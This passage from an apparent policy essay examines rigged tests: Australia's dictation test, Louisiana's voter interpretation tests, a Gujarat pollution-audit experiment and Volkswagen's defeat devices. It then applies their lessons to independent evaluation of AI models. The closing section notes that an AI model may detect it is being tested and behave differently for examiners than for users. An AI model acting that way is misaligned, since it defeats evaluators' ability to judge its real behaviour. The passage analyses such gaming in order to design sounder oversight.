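Four of the five judges found for Kisch. They held that a European language had to be the standard, everyday speech of a European community. The 1931 census had found fewer than 7,000 people in Scotland who spoke only Gaelic, out of more than 4.5 million. Justice Starke dissented, pointing out that Gaelic was much older than English and that people still used it every day in the Highlands. He complained that his colleagues had left no rule for deciding what a European language was.

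Several judges in the majority chose their words carefully. Justice Rich wrote that Parliament seemed to have intended "the appearance of imposing a standard of education". Justice Dixon described the language as a test of a person's fitness "ostensibly at least", and distinguished what Parliament had laid down from how officials might later apply it. Justice Evatt was the most direct, writing that by choosing one language over another, an official "might be enabled to cause the immigrant to fail".

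Evatt argued that Australia had led other governments to expect an elementary test in a language that they would recognise, and that the officers had broken this promise by using Gaelic. He did not ask whether failing a test in an unfamiliar language should count. The officers would have kept the promise by using any standard language that Kisch didn't know, so the judgment ruled out Gaelic but still let officers fail people by choosing a language in this way.

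### Mrs Freer's Italian tests

Two years later the government used the test on Mabel Freer, an Englishwoman born in British India. She was travelling to Australia with Edward Dewar, an army lieutenant who had written to his wife asking for a divorce. His family and the military authorities wanted her kept away, and Thomas Paterson, the Minister for the Interior, agreed to exclude her as an undesirable person. On 20 October 1936 officers at Fremantle gave her the test in Italian, which she could not speak. She failed and went on to New Zealand.

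Dewar said the decision was made even earlier. *The Freer Case*, a newspaper report archived on Papers Past, reports that his family wrote to him in India, long before anyone in Australia had heard of Freer, and threatened to have any woman who came back with him excluded. Dewar was not a neutral witness, but if he was right, his relatives had chosen the result of the dictation test before they knew who would take it.

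Freer decided to try again, this time at Sydney. On 1 December, the Evening Post's *Minister's Determination* (1936) relayed to New Zealand readers a report from the Sydney *Sun* that she would face a fresh test "in some language she does not understand", and that Paterson had instructed the Customs Department accordingly. On 4 December, the day she arrived, the Otago Daily Times' *The Freer Case* (1936) also reported the coming test and added that two ministers, Menzies and Hughes, favoured lifting the ban.

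This was the instruction from the confidential circulars, applied to a named person and printed three days before the test. Historians usually have to reconstruct such an order from archives, but a reader in Wellington could have written down the result of this test in advance and checked it on the Saturday.

The officers at Sydney dictated a weather report in Italian, and Freer failed again. Her lawyers applied for habeas corpus, an order to release someone held unlawfully. According to Papers Past's *Mrs Freer Refused Entry*, the court heard evidence and dismissed the application, and her ship left for New Zealand that afternoon. The judge, Evatt, had written in Kisch's case that an official could make someone fail by choosing the language. He found that the government had followed the process in the act, but added that he was not endorsing the justice of its decision.

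Minahan had probably failed a fair question, and three High Court judges faulted his test because the passage was not read a second time. Freer's failure showed only that she did not know Italian, but it stood because the officers had made no mistake. None of these judgments decided whether a result that officials had arranged beforehand was valid. The judges had little reason to ask, because under the act anyone who failed to write the passage was a prohibited immigrant, and the officer did not have to give that person a chance of passing.

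The Kisch and Freer cases exposed the dictation test more clearly than the annual returns could, because both people's education was already known. Kisch was a professional writer and Freer an educated Englishwoman, yet both officially failed a test of education. Their failures showed, without any calculation of pass rates, that the result had nothing to do with their schooling. An auditor who submits a planted case likewise needs a person whose true ability is known.

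### Who knew, and who minded

The results were never much of a secret. *Australia's Immigrants* (1909), a short item published that May in the Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper, summarised the return for the previous year, which showed that 108 people had been refused, 83 of them Chinese. The item did not mention that one person had passed.

By 1928 the press was treating the test as a joke. *Language Tricks* (1928), a letter from Sydney in the Southland Times, reported that nobody had passed the previous year. It also told of a Dutchman, a great linguist, whom customs failed with a test in Gaelic. The story may be a tall tale, since in it the courts accepted Gaelic, which they did not do in Kisch's case. If an unwanted person did pass one test, the writer explained, officials would certainly devise a second to "plough" him, and this was "the beauty and the utility" of the act. In 1931 *Australia's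 Joke* (Papers Past) described a young stowaway from New Zealand who had sat the test "which no one has yet passed". In fact 52 people had passed, but the claim shows the test's reputation.

The sham was easy to detect, but detecting it changed nothing, because almost everyone who could have stopped the test was content with what it did. Most members of Parliament had wanted Asian immigrants kept out, and in 1901 they had argued mainly about whether the test would be strict enough. They therefore welcomed returns that showed that nobody had passed. An auditor who reported in 1912 that nobody could pass would only have confirmed to them that the law was working.

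The British government had a better reason to object, since it had insisted on a law that did not insult Indians or the Japanese. But the act had the inoffensive wording it had asked for. While the federal bill was before Parliament, Walite Shah and ten other Indian residents of Victoria wrote to Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, to ask what the difference was "between an Indian and any other member of the British nation". Williams found only one apparent reply, in which Chamberlain said that the act did not seem to cast "any reflection upon any class of His Majesty's subjects". Hansard (1905) records that in March 1905 a member of the House of Commons asked how many people Australia had excluded, from which nations and on what grounds. Chamberlain's successor did not have the information to answer fully, although section 17 required the Australian minister to report it each year.

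The people who failed the test minded very much, but most were on a ship or in custody, and they had no vote in Australia and needed money and a lawyer to challenge the result. A win in court helped only the person who won, and the department then corrected its procedure.

*The Dictation Test* observes that testing a European sometimes caused a public outcry, which testing anyone else never did, and that Australians remember Kisch but have largely forgotten the thousands of others. In *Mabel Freer*, Hinchcliffe asks why one woman's exclusion became a scandal when officials had turned away so many migrants for their skin colour.

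The complaints made on Freer's behalf suggest an answer. Her supporters objected that officials had given the test to the wrong person, and hardly any of their complaints were about the fact that nobody could pass it. They said that the minister had acted arbitrarily, that he had punished her and not Dewar for the affair, and that he had applied a law meant to protect White Australia to a white British subject.

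Paterson seems to have understood this. When the newspapers began criticising him, he took up Walter Hunt's claim that Freer was "half-Sinhalese" and cabled India, Ceylon and Britain for proof. He found none, and a tabloid revealed that Hunt had been to prison for perjury. Freer's education would have been the same whatever her ancestry, but if Hunt's story had been true, many of her defenders would probably have stopped supporting her.

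Officers sometimes used the test against Europeans too. York found in *The 224 Excluded Maltese* that they excluded 208 Maltese with it in 1916 alone. The Maltese were British subjects from a European island, so their exclusion fits poorly with a policy supposedly based on keeping out Asians. York concludes that their British status made no difference to their exclusion.

Papers Past's *Mrs Freer's Case* reports that on 2 June 1937 the cabinet finally decided to admit Freer, after considering a letter from her solicitor, who argued that it would be unjust to continue the ban. Her Italian played no part in the decision. Ministers had decided the result of her tests, and they reversed it because keeping her out had become more embarrassing than letting her in. They left the test unchanged for everyone else.

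### What replaced the test in 1958

The Immigration Restriction Act, with its many amendments, stayed in force until 1958. York dates the test's decline as the main method of exclusion to the years after the First World War, when other amendments and the test's reputation kept people from travelling to Australia. The National Archives of Australia describes changing attitudes to the act within Australia and the harm it did to relations with Asian countries. Australia had disguised exclusion as a test to avoid offending foreign governments, but by the 1950s the disguise itself offended them.

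The entry permits that replaced the test were more honest in one respect, because the government no longer had to record that a cook from Hong Kong had failed to write Estonian, or prosecute him for it. But the officials who had decided whom to test now decided who got a permit, under the same White Australia policy, which lasted for many more years.

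## Voter literacy tests in the American South and the comparison of graded papers

Registrars in the American South, the local officials who enrolled voters, had to fail Black applicants and pass white ones on what was officially the same test, whereas Australian officers set out to fail everyone they tested. Investigators in the South could therefore compare accepted answers with rejected ones, while the Australian returns had no accepted answers to compare.

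Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race. The U.S. Supreme Court's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) describes how seven Southern states got around it from 1890. They made literacy a condition of voting when more than two-thirds of their Black adults, but less than a quarter of their white adults, could not read or write. To keep illiterate whites on the rolls, they added alternatives such as "understanding" or "interpreting" a passage of law. Ben Tillman, who dominated South Carolina's constitutional convention of 1895, told the delegates that such a clause involved no fraud: "It is just simply showing partiality, perhaps".

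### A test that Louisiana hardly used for thirty years

Louisiana's constitution of 1921 required applicants to give "a reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. Registrars rarely applied this test, because the Democratic Party already kept Black voters out of its primary, the only election that mattered in the state. After the Supreme Court outlawed white primaries in 1944, the number of Black registered voters rose from 1,029 to 161,410 by March 1956, about 15% of all registered voters.

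By then the legislature had set up what people called the Segregation Committee. Its chairman, state senator William Rainach, also helped to found the Citizens' Councils, a network of segregationist groups. *Brief for the United States* (Cox, Marshall and colleagues, 1964), the federal government's argument to the Supreme Court, describes how Council members then challenged the registrations of Black voters on technical grounds. In Red River Parish (parishes are Louisiana's counties) they challenged 1,146 of the 1,362 Black voters and 27 of the 3,585 white ones. Those struck off had to register again, and this time the registrar made them interpret the constitution. White voters who had never taken the test stayed on the roll.

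In late 1958 and early 1959, registrars had to attend meetings at which the committee's lawyer, William Shaw, gave them 24 test cards. He told them that the test measured "native intelligence", and that most white people had it and most Black people did not. Mary Flournoy, a former registrar of Winn Parish, testified that Rainach told her she could use the cards if she couldn't fail Black applicants any other way, and that he "wanted me to pull those hard cards on colored people".

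### How a registrar chose who passed

A registrar first decided whom to test. The law said that applicants must "be able to" interpret the constitution, and the registrar of La Salle Parish took this to mean that they did not always have to do so. His colleague in Lincoln Parish tested only some people because she "could tell when they were qualified". In a separate case about Webster Parish, 31 Black witnesses testified that they had failed the oral test at least once, while 27 white witnesses had registered without taking it. The registrar there turned away Black applicants who included three school principals and a dentist.

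The registrar also chose the passage. Louisiana's constitution had 443 sections, some on freedom of religion and others on how the state and the parishes should divide the tax on sulphur. Some registrars opened the book at random. In Plaquemines Parish, the registrar had 25 cards. Cox and colleagues found that in 1959, 96% of the 1,586 white applicants there got one of the two easiest cards, which had clauses on freedom of speech and freedom of religion. No Black applicant got either card. If the cards had been chosen at random, about 8% of applicants would have gotten one of those two.

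White applicants could also get help. When the Plaquemines registrar asked for an interpretation of the Tenth Amendment on 20 January 1956, 30 of 31 white applicants wrote the same two words, "States rights". One day in September 1958, all twelve white applicants wrote nearly the same long sentence about self-government, and a year later another twelve gave the same medium-length answer. People who had worked out the meaning for themselves would not have changed their wording together. *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (Wisdom, 1963) records that one white applicant signed the sample answer card by mistake.

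Finally, the registrar graded the answer without a written standard. One Black applicant reported being told that her answer was right but "wasn't like she wanted me to say it".

Figures from Ouachita Parish, from March 1956 to August 1962, show how well such a system can hide:

| Applicants | Passed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 819 | 493 | 37.6% |
| White | 11,555 | 53 | 0.5% |
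| All | 12,374 | 546 | 4.2% |

Australia's returns looked suspicious because nobody passed, but in Ouachita almost 96% of applicants did, so an auditor who saw only the overall pass rate would have thought the test was easy. Splitting the figures by race reveals a gap in pass rates but does not prove that anyone rigged the test. In 1920, 44% of Black adults in Louisiana were illiterate, compared with 12% of white adults, so even an honest reading test might have failed more Black applicants. To rule out that explanation, the government had to compare individual applicants and their answers.

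### Setting the answers side by side

The Civil Rights Act of 1960 gave the US Attorney General access to local voting records. Justice Department lawyers entered microfilm copies into evidence and prepared displays for the judges. One display showed the similar answers that 55 white applicants in Plaquemines gave over four days in October 1960. The court in that case concluded that all 55 had either received help or copied a written answer.

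The government sued the state of Louisiana itself in December 1961. Judge Wisdom, who wrote the opinion for a federal court of three judges, drew on evidence from several parishes, including these answers:

| Passage | The applicant's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana constitution, article 1, section 3 | "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" | Accepted from a white applicant |
| Tax on railway rolling stock whose owners live outside the state | If the owner lives elsewhere, the tax may not exceed forty mills on the dollar | Rejected from a Black teacher |
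| Search and seizure (Fourth Amendment) | Nobody can enter a house and take belongings without a warrant that specifies what to search for and seize | Rejected from a Black teacher |
| The right to assemble peaceably | One may assemble, or belong to any group one chooses, within the law | Rejected from a Black applicant |

This comparison doesn't depend on where the pass mark should have been. A strict examiner would have failed the first answer and a lenient one would have passed all four, but no examiner applying a single standard would have passed the first and failed the other three. The passages differed in difficulty, which would normally make the comparison unfair, but the registrars had chosen them and the Black applicants did better on harder ones.

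One careless grade could produce a pair like this. Wisdom conceded that any single incident might be the fault of one registrar, but relied on the "great number" of examples to show that the discrimination was a policy. One judge, West, dissented.

The evidence was less clear-cut than the table suggests. The misspelled answer came from one of a few parishes that used written tests, but both teachers were tested orally and described their answers later in court. The one who had interpreted the tax on rolling stock could not repeat her answer word for word. Witnesses who had been refused the vote also had a reason to remember their answers as better than they were. Some rejected answers were poor. A Black minister said that to search "you would have to get an authorized authority to read a warrant", which is muddled but correctly connects searches with warrants.

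The applicants' schooling was easier to check than their memories. In Bienville Parish, at least five Black teachers failed, including two with master's degrees from Columbia and Stanford, while white applicants who had never been to school passed. Wisdom also mentions a registrar who could fail eight Black teachers while passing eight illiterate whites. The claim that the eight whites passed is less certain, because Cox and colleagues took that number from state statistics, which showed eight more illiterate whites on the roll in East Feliciana. Those eight may never have taken the test, but the office still registered them while turning teachers away.

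Louisiana offered no evidence in reply. Wisdom's court struck down the interpretation test in November 1963, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Louisiana v. United States* on 8 March 1965. Justice Hugo Black wrote that this was "not a test, but a trap", sufficient to stop "even the most brilliant man". The state had admitted that its laws gave registrars no definite, objective standard. The judges found that this made the test unconstitutional as written, as well as in how registrars had used it.

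The opinion also cites registration figures from the 21 parishes where the government had shown that registrars used the test. Black registration there fell from 25,361 to 10,351, while white registration rose. By the end of 1962, according to Wisdom, 8.6% of Black adults and 66.1% of white adults in those parishes were on the rolls. The test cannot account for the whole decline, since challenges by the Citizens' Councils had already removed many of these voters, but it helped keep them from registering again.

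While the case was going on, Louisiana introduced a "citizenship" test, with six multiple-choice questions on each of ten cards. An applicant drew a card and had to answer four questions correctly, so the registrar had much less discretion. The courts nevertheless barred the 21 parishes from using it on people who had been old enough to register under the old test, unless every voter registered again. Most white adults were already on the roll, many of them after giving an answer that would have failed the new test. Even an honest test would therefore have applied mainly to Black applicants and preserved the results of the rigged one. The court also ordered monthly registration reports from those parishes so that it could check whether the results changed under the new rules.

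### Records, comparable applicants and the power to look

Graded papers can be compared only if someone kept them. Most registrars in the 21 parishes gave the test orally and kept no records, or almost none. They were not required to keep any, and a registrar who suspected that investigators might come had good reason not to.

The comparison also requires applicants who are alike in some way the examiner did not control, such as having answered the same question or having a known level of schooling. If the examiner fails everyone, there are no accepted answers to compare, so the method would have been little use against the dictation test. The investigator must also have a legal right to see the papers, because an official who is rigging a test is unlikely to hand them over.

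Mississippi seems to have understood that voting records could be used as evidence. In *United States v. Mississippi* (1965), decided on the same day as the Louisiana case, the federal government alleged that a 1960 state law allowed officials to destroy some of these records, in violation of federal law. It also alleged that the state had used its interpretation test and other rules since 1890 to keep Black people from voting. A lower court had dismissed the suit without a trial, and the Supreme Court sent it back to be tried without deciding whether the allegations were true.

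Before the dismissal, Mississippi had demanded that the government set out its facts in written answers, which helped put the evidence against the state on record. According to the University of Mississippi, which holds the answers, much of the analysis in them goes down to county level, and Justice Black quoted from them extensively in his opinion.

### Suspending tests on the basis of turnout

Proving discrimination was slow, even with access to the records. Preparing a single case could take 6,000 hours of reading registration papers. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, the Justice Department litigated for four years, and courts twice found widespread discrimination. Over that period, the number of Black registered voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults.

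Officials who lost in court could also change their methods. A federal appeals court ordered the registrars of Forrest County, Mississippi, to help Black applicants and overlook their minor mistakes, as they had done for white applicants. The state legislature promptly required everyone to complete the form without help or errors. Elsewhere, some officials closed the registration office.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 no longer required anyone to compare papers before a test could be stopped. It suspended tests in any state or county that met two conditions:

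- it had a literacy, knowledge, character or similar test in force on 1 November 1964;
- fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered on that date, or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election.

The coverage formula in the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia, along with 26 counties in North Carolina. It also applied to Alaska and a few counties in Arizona, Hawaii and Idaho. Covered places needed federal approval for new voting rules, so they could not easily replace one discriminatory rule with another.

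South Carolina objected that low turnout might have nothing to do with race. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied for the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had started with places where it had evidence of discrimination and then looked for what they had in common. They all used tests, which had long been used to keep Black people from voting, and their turnout in 1964 was at least 12 points below the national average. A formula based on those shared features was bound to fit the places they came from. Warren also made a more useful check of the places the formula left out, noting that Congress had found no recent racial discrimination involving tests there.

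Warren accepted that the formula might cover some innocent places. They could be exempted by satisfying a federal court in Washington that they had not used tests to discriminate in the previous five years. This put the burden of proof on the state, which Warren thought reasonable because its officials knew best how they had behaved. By early 1966, Alaska and four of the counties in Arizona and Idaho had applied for exemption. South Carolina wanted to keep testing voters and to do it fairly. Warren replied, as in the Louisiana case, that a fair test would still preserve the results of the unfair one. Congress had rejected making everyone register again because it considered this too harsh on whites who had voted all their adult lives.

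In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court barred the government from continuing to use the formula for deciding which places needed approval for new voting rules. The decision did not bring back literacy tests. In his introduction for students to Warren's opinion in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), John Dinan explains that the *Shelby County* Court objected that Congress had not taken account of registration and turnout figures since the early 1970s.

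The objection is serious for any rule triggered by results, since figures from the 1960s and early 1970s are weak evidence of how a registrar behaves forty years later. Recalculating the formula after every election would have kept it current, but releasing each place as soon as its figures improved could have ended federal supervision too early, because that supervision might have been the reason registration rose. Chief Justice John Roberts left Congress free to write a new formula "based on current conditions". According to Dinan, Congress had not managed to do so in the following decade.

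## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the experiment that changed who paid them

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditors almost always reported that the dust in a factory's smoke was within the legal limit. Because so few factories were rejected, there was hardly anyone to go to court, as rejected applicants had in Australia and Louisiana. Economists found the false passes by measuring the pollution again. They then ran a randomised experiment to see whether auditors would be more truthful if factories no longer chose and paid them.

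### How factories bought their audits

In 1995, farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop the dumping of industrial effluent into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by making pollution audits compulsory, in addition to inspections by the understaffed state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

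An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report, and it could cut off water and electricity to a plant that did not file one.

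Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the business said that 10,000 to 15,000 was enough to buy a report. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Making up readings is cruder than sham compliance, but the board received the same standard form whether or not the readings were real.

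Everyone involved knew that the system worked badly. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them, and lost. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use against anyone, so it hardly reviewed them. In *The plumbing of third party audits*, gulzar05 (2017), a blogger on Indian public policy, suggests that the board put up with this for so long because the court had ordered the reports and, as long as the court was satisfied, the board had no reason to take on the cost and trouble of running the audits itself.

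### Readings just below the limit

To find out what the plants were really emitting, Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to do back-checks. The colleges visited the plants unannounced after the auditors had been there, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. In their own audit work, the colleges served a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for these customers.

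The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These are the results for plants under the old system:

| Particulate reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |

Bunching below a limit is suspicious, as in the vehicle inspections that Pierce and Snyder studied, but it can have innocent causes. A plant might clean its smoke just enough to comply, to save money, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case the back-checks would have bunched in the same place, but they were spread widely on both sides of the limit.

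The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor bribed to protect dirty plants would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse. Duflo and colleagues think it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure the actual pollution. Many auditors therefore seem to have given the same default answer for clean and dirty plants.

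These figures also show that passing an audit was weak evidence that a plant was under the limit. Even on the assumption most favourable to the auditors, that all of the 7% of plants reported over the limit really were over it, they would have passed 52 of every 59 plants that were over. A plant picked at random had a 59% chance of being over the limit, and a plant that had passed its audit would still have had a 56% chance (52 out of 93).

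Across all the water and air pollutants compared, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, against about 56% of back-check readings. Duflo and colleagues treat the 29-percentage-point difference as the rate of false passes. Strictly, it is a net figure, because any plants that auditors wrongly failed would partly cancel out the ones they wrongly passed.

### The experiment

The sample was every plant in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor, 473 in all, most of them textile factories. Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system (233 plants) and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

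- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days or so after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
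- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. The plants' auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. In choosing which plants to check, the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so that they could compare the same audit firm under both sets of rules.

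| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | Auditors | Back-checks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The gap shrank by 81%, but some auditors kept misreporting their readings. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there. (The percentages for the new system are approximate because they come from adding up the paper's regression estimates.)

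Better auditors volunteering for the new system does not seem to explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the back-check reading at each plant, gives a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

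The plants' own behaviour can't explain most of the original gap either. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters that day and switched them off before the back-check. But plants under the new system also knew the date, and most of the gap disappeared for them.

### Whether the air and water got cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Including them mattered because more than a quarter of the 473 plants had filed none in the first year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file.

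Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the particulate readings had been badly falsified. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

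The share of readings within the limit hardly changed either. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board punished violations. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Once auditors reported truthfully, plants far over the limit had much more to fear than plants slightly over it.

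A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also influence the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because the plants with those readings also had long records of violations and other high readings.

### Which of the reforms did the work

The experiment cannot show the effect of each reform on its own, because every plant under the new system was subject to all of them. Testing each reform separately would have taken many more plants.

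Auditors' reported readings under the new system drifted down during the first year as the plants became cleaner. They then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy pay began, while readings under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed that winter. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked at a plant under the old system, where they did not expect checks, then reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

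Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that any one of the reforms would have worked alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no supervision can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins clients even when someone occasionally checks the readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

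The critic gulzar05 objects that the experiment proved only that a demanding double audit works when committed research staff supervise the second audit. He or she argues that weak public agencies cannot run such a system at scale, and that a trial of single audits would have helped officials more. This seems unfair to the research, since nobody had measured false passes in this way before the back-checks, but the critic was right about what the board would adopt.

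### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012. The High Court, which had created the audits, also had to approve the reforms, and they took effect in January 2015. New software assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and the board set a fixed fee.

As of 2019, according to 3ie, the board had not introduced back-checks, and officials were still reading through the audit reports instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reasons were a shortage of staff and money, and perhaps resistance from the auditors. Without back-checks, the board also had no basis for paying auditors by accuracy. Gujarat therefore adopted a combination of reforms that the experiment had not tested, without the back-checks that would have let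 the board see whether it was working.

Later evidence is not encouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–2019. The air readings in them did not match those from the board's own inspections or from chimney sensors at some plants. This mismatch shows that the board had independent figures to compare with the audits and was not using them well, but it does not show that auditors had gone back to inventing passing results. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the differences, and most of the units were in industries such as power, cement and oil refining, not the smaller textile plants of the experiment. The sensors may also be wrong, since CAG's *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* found that the board had no system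 for checking how well they worked.

Other regulators praised the reform more often than they adopted it. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in its guidance, and India's government think tank recommended the model to the states. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on versions of it but changed nothing. As of 2019, factories in both states only had to certify their own compliance once a year.

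Some of the same economists later ran another trial in Surat. Of 344 factories with continuous sensors in their chimneys, a randomly chosen half joined a market in permits to emit particulates. According to J-PAL, the factories in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30% compared with the rest. This supports the view that factories respond when a regulator measures their pollution and makes it expensive, but the trial did not test who should pay an auditor.

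The closest national version of the Gujarat reform is the Environment Audit Rules, which India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. Rule 13 requires random assignment of auditors, but rule 3 also lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. It is not obvious how to reconcile the two rules. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies will be able to hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules forbid auditors to have financial ties to a company or accept gifts from it, but they leave who pays the audit fee to later guidelines.

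A new agency must certify the auditors and monitor their performance, though the rule listing its duties does not mention back-checks. The ministry gave the job to the National Productivity Council in March 2026. In June, the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* still said that application forms for auditors would be available soon. The state pollution boards could in principle do the back-checks, but nearly half of their posts were vacant in 2025.

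### Applying the reforms to AI evaluation

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. An AI company that commissions an outside evaluation of its model creates the same conflict of interest, and it can also deny a critical evaluator access to its next model.

Central payment would be the easiest reform to transfer to AI evaluations. A regulator could collect a levy from every frontier developer and pay evaluators a fixed fee that covers a thorough job. Lawmakers can decide how evaluators are paid without first agreeing on what makes a model safe. Illinois has rules on auditor pay for its required AI audits.

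Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations because few companies train frontier models and few evaluators can test them for the most specialised dangers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and a developer will worry about sharing its secrets with a new evaluator every year. Duflo and colleagues see a similar problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They add that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to lose, but that American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator.

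Back-checks are easier for AI in one way. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings. But an AI developer can give a second evaluator an exact copy of the model the first one tested, with the same settings. If both evaluators ask it the same questions many times and get very different scores, at least one of them needs to explain its result.

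It is hard to know which score is right. Everyone in Gujarat agreed on what a particulate reading was, where in the chimney to take it and how. There is no such agreement on how to measure whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. If a second evaluator draws out a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the first may have been corrupt or may only have been worse at writing prompts. If neither finds anything, both may have prompted the model poorly. A repeat test can therefore show that a pass was wrong, but it cannot confirm that a pass was right the way a second chimney reading can.

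This makes accuracy pay risky. A pollution auditor who matched the back-check was probably close to the truth. But AI evaluators who were paid more for agreeing with each other would earn most by using the same standard prompts as everyone else, and would lose money by finding something the back-checker had missed. Planted cases would be a better basis for the bonus. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector randomly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. A regulator should not pollute a river to test an auditor, but it could include one of Kaur's reference models among the real ones.

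Checking whether results bunch just below a limit will seldom work for AI evaluations. It requires a numerical limit, which the EU's AI Act lacks, and many readings, but each developer releases only a few frontier models a year. If a company has set its own limit, a score just below it is a good reason to repeat the test, though a single score can't show bunching. A more careful cheat than the auditors in Gujarat would also avoid bunching by spreading the invented readings over a believable range.

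Honest results would also need consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the board was willing to cut off their electricity. If a law requires an evaluation but lets the developer decide what the result means, the developer may go ahead with the release even after an honest evaluator reports a serious danger.

The new system in Gujarat also left the plants one way to cheat. They still knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters just for that day. An unannounced back-check could catch this, but the accuracy formula would then have counted the discrepancy as the auditor's error, even though the auditor had reported the reading correctly.

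## Volkswagen's test-detecting cars and AI models that differ between test and use

A factory in Gujarat could clean up just for the day of its audit, and Volkswagen automated this trick in its diesel cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. US law prohibits such software, known as a "defeat device".

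An AI model can also behave differently for examiners than for users. Sometimes the developer has given the examiners a different model, and sometimes the model detects that it is being tested.

### Accurate certificates for dirty cars

In a laboratory emissions test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers and instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars. It also makes the test easy to recognise, because drivers on real roads turn the steering wheel and don't follow a published schedule. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen eventually told regulators that the cars had a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification testing.

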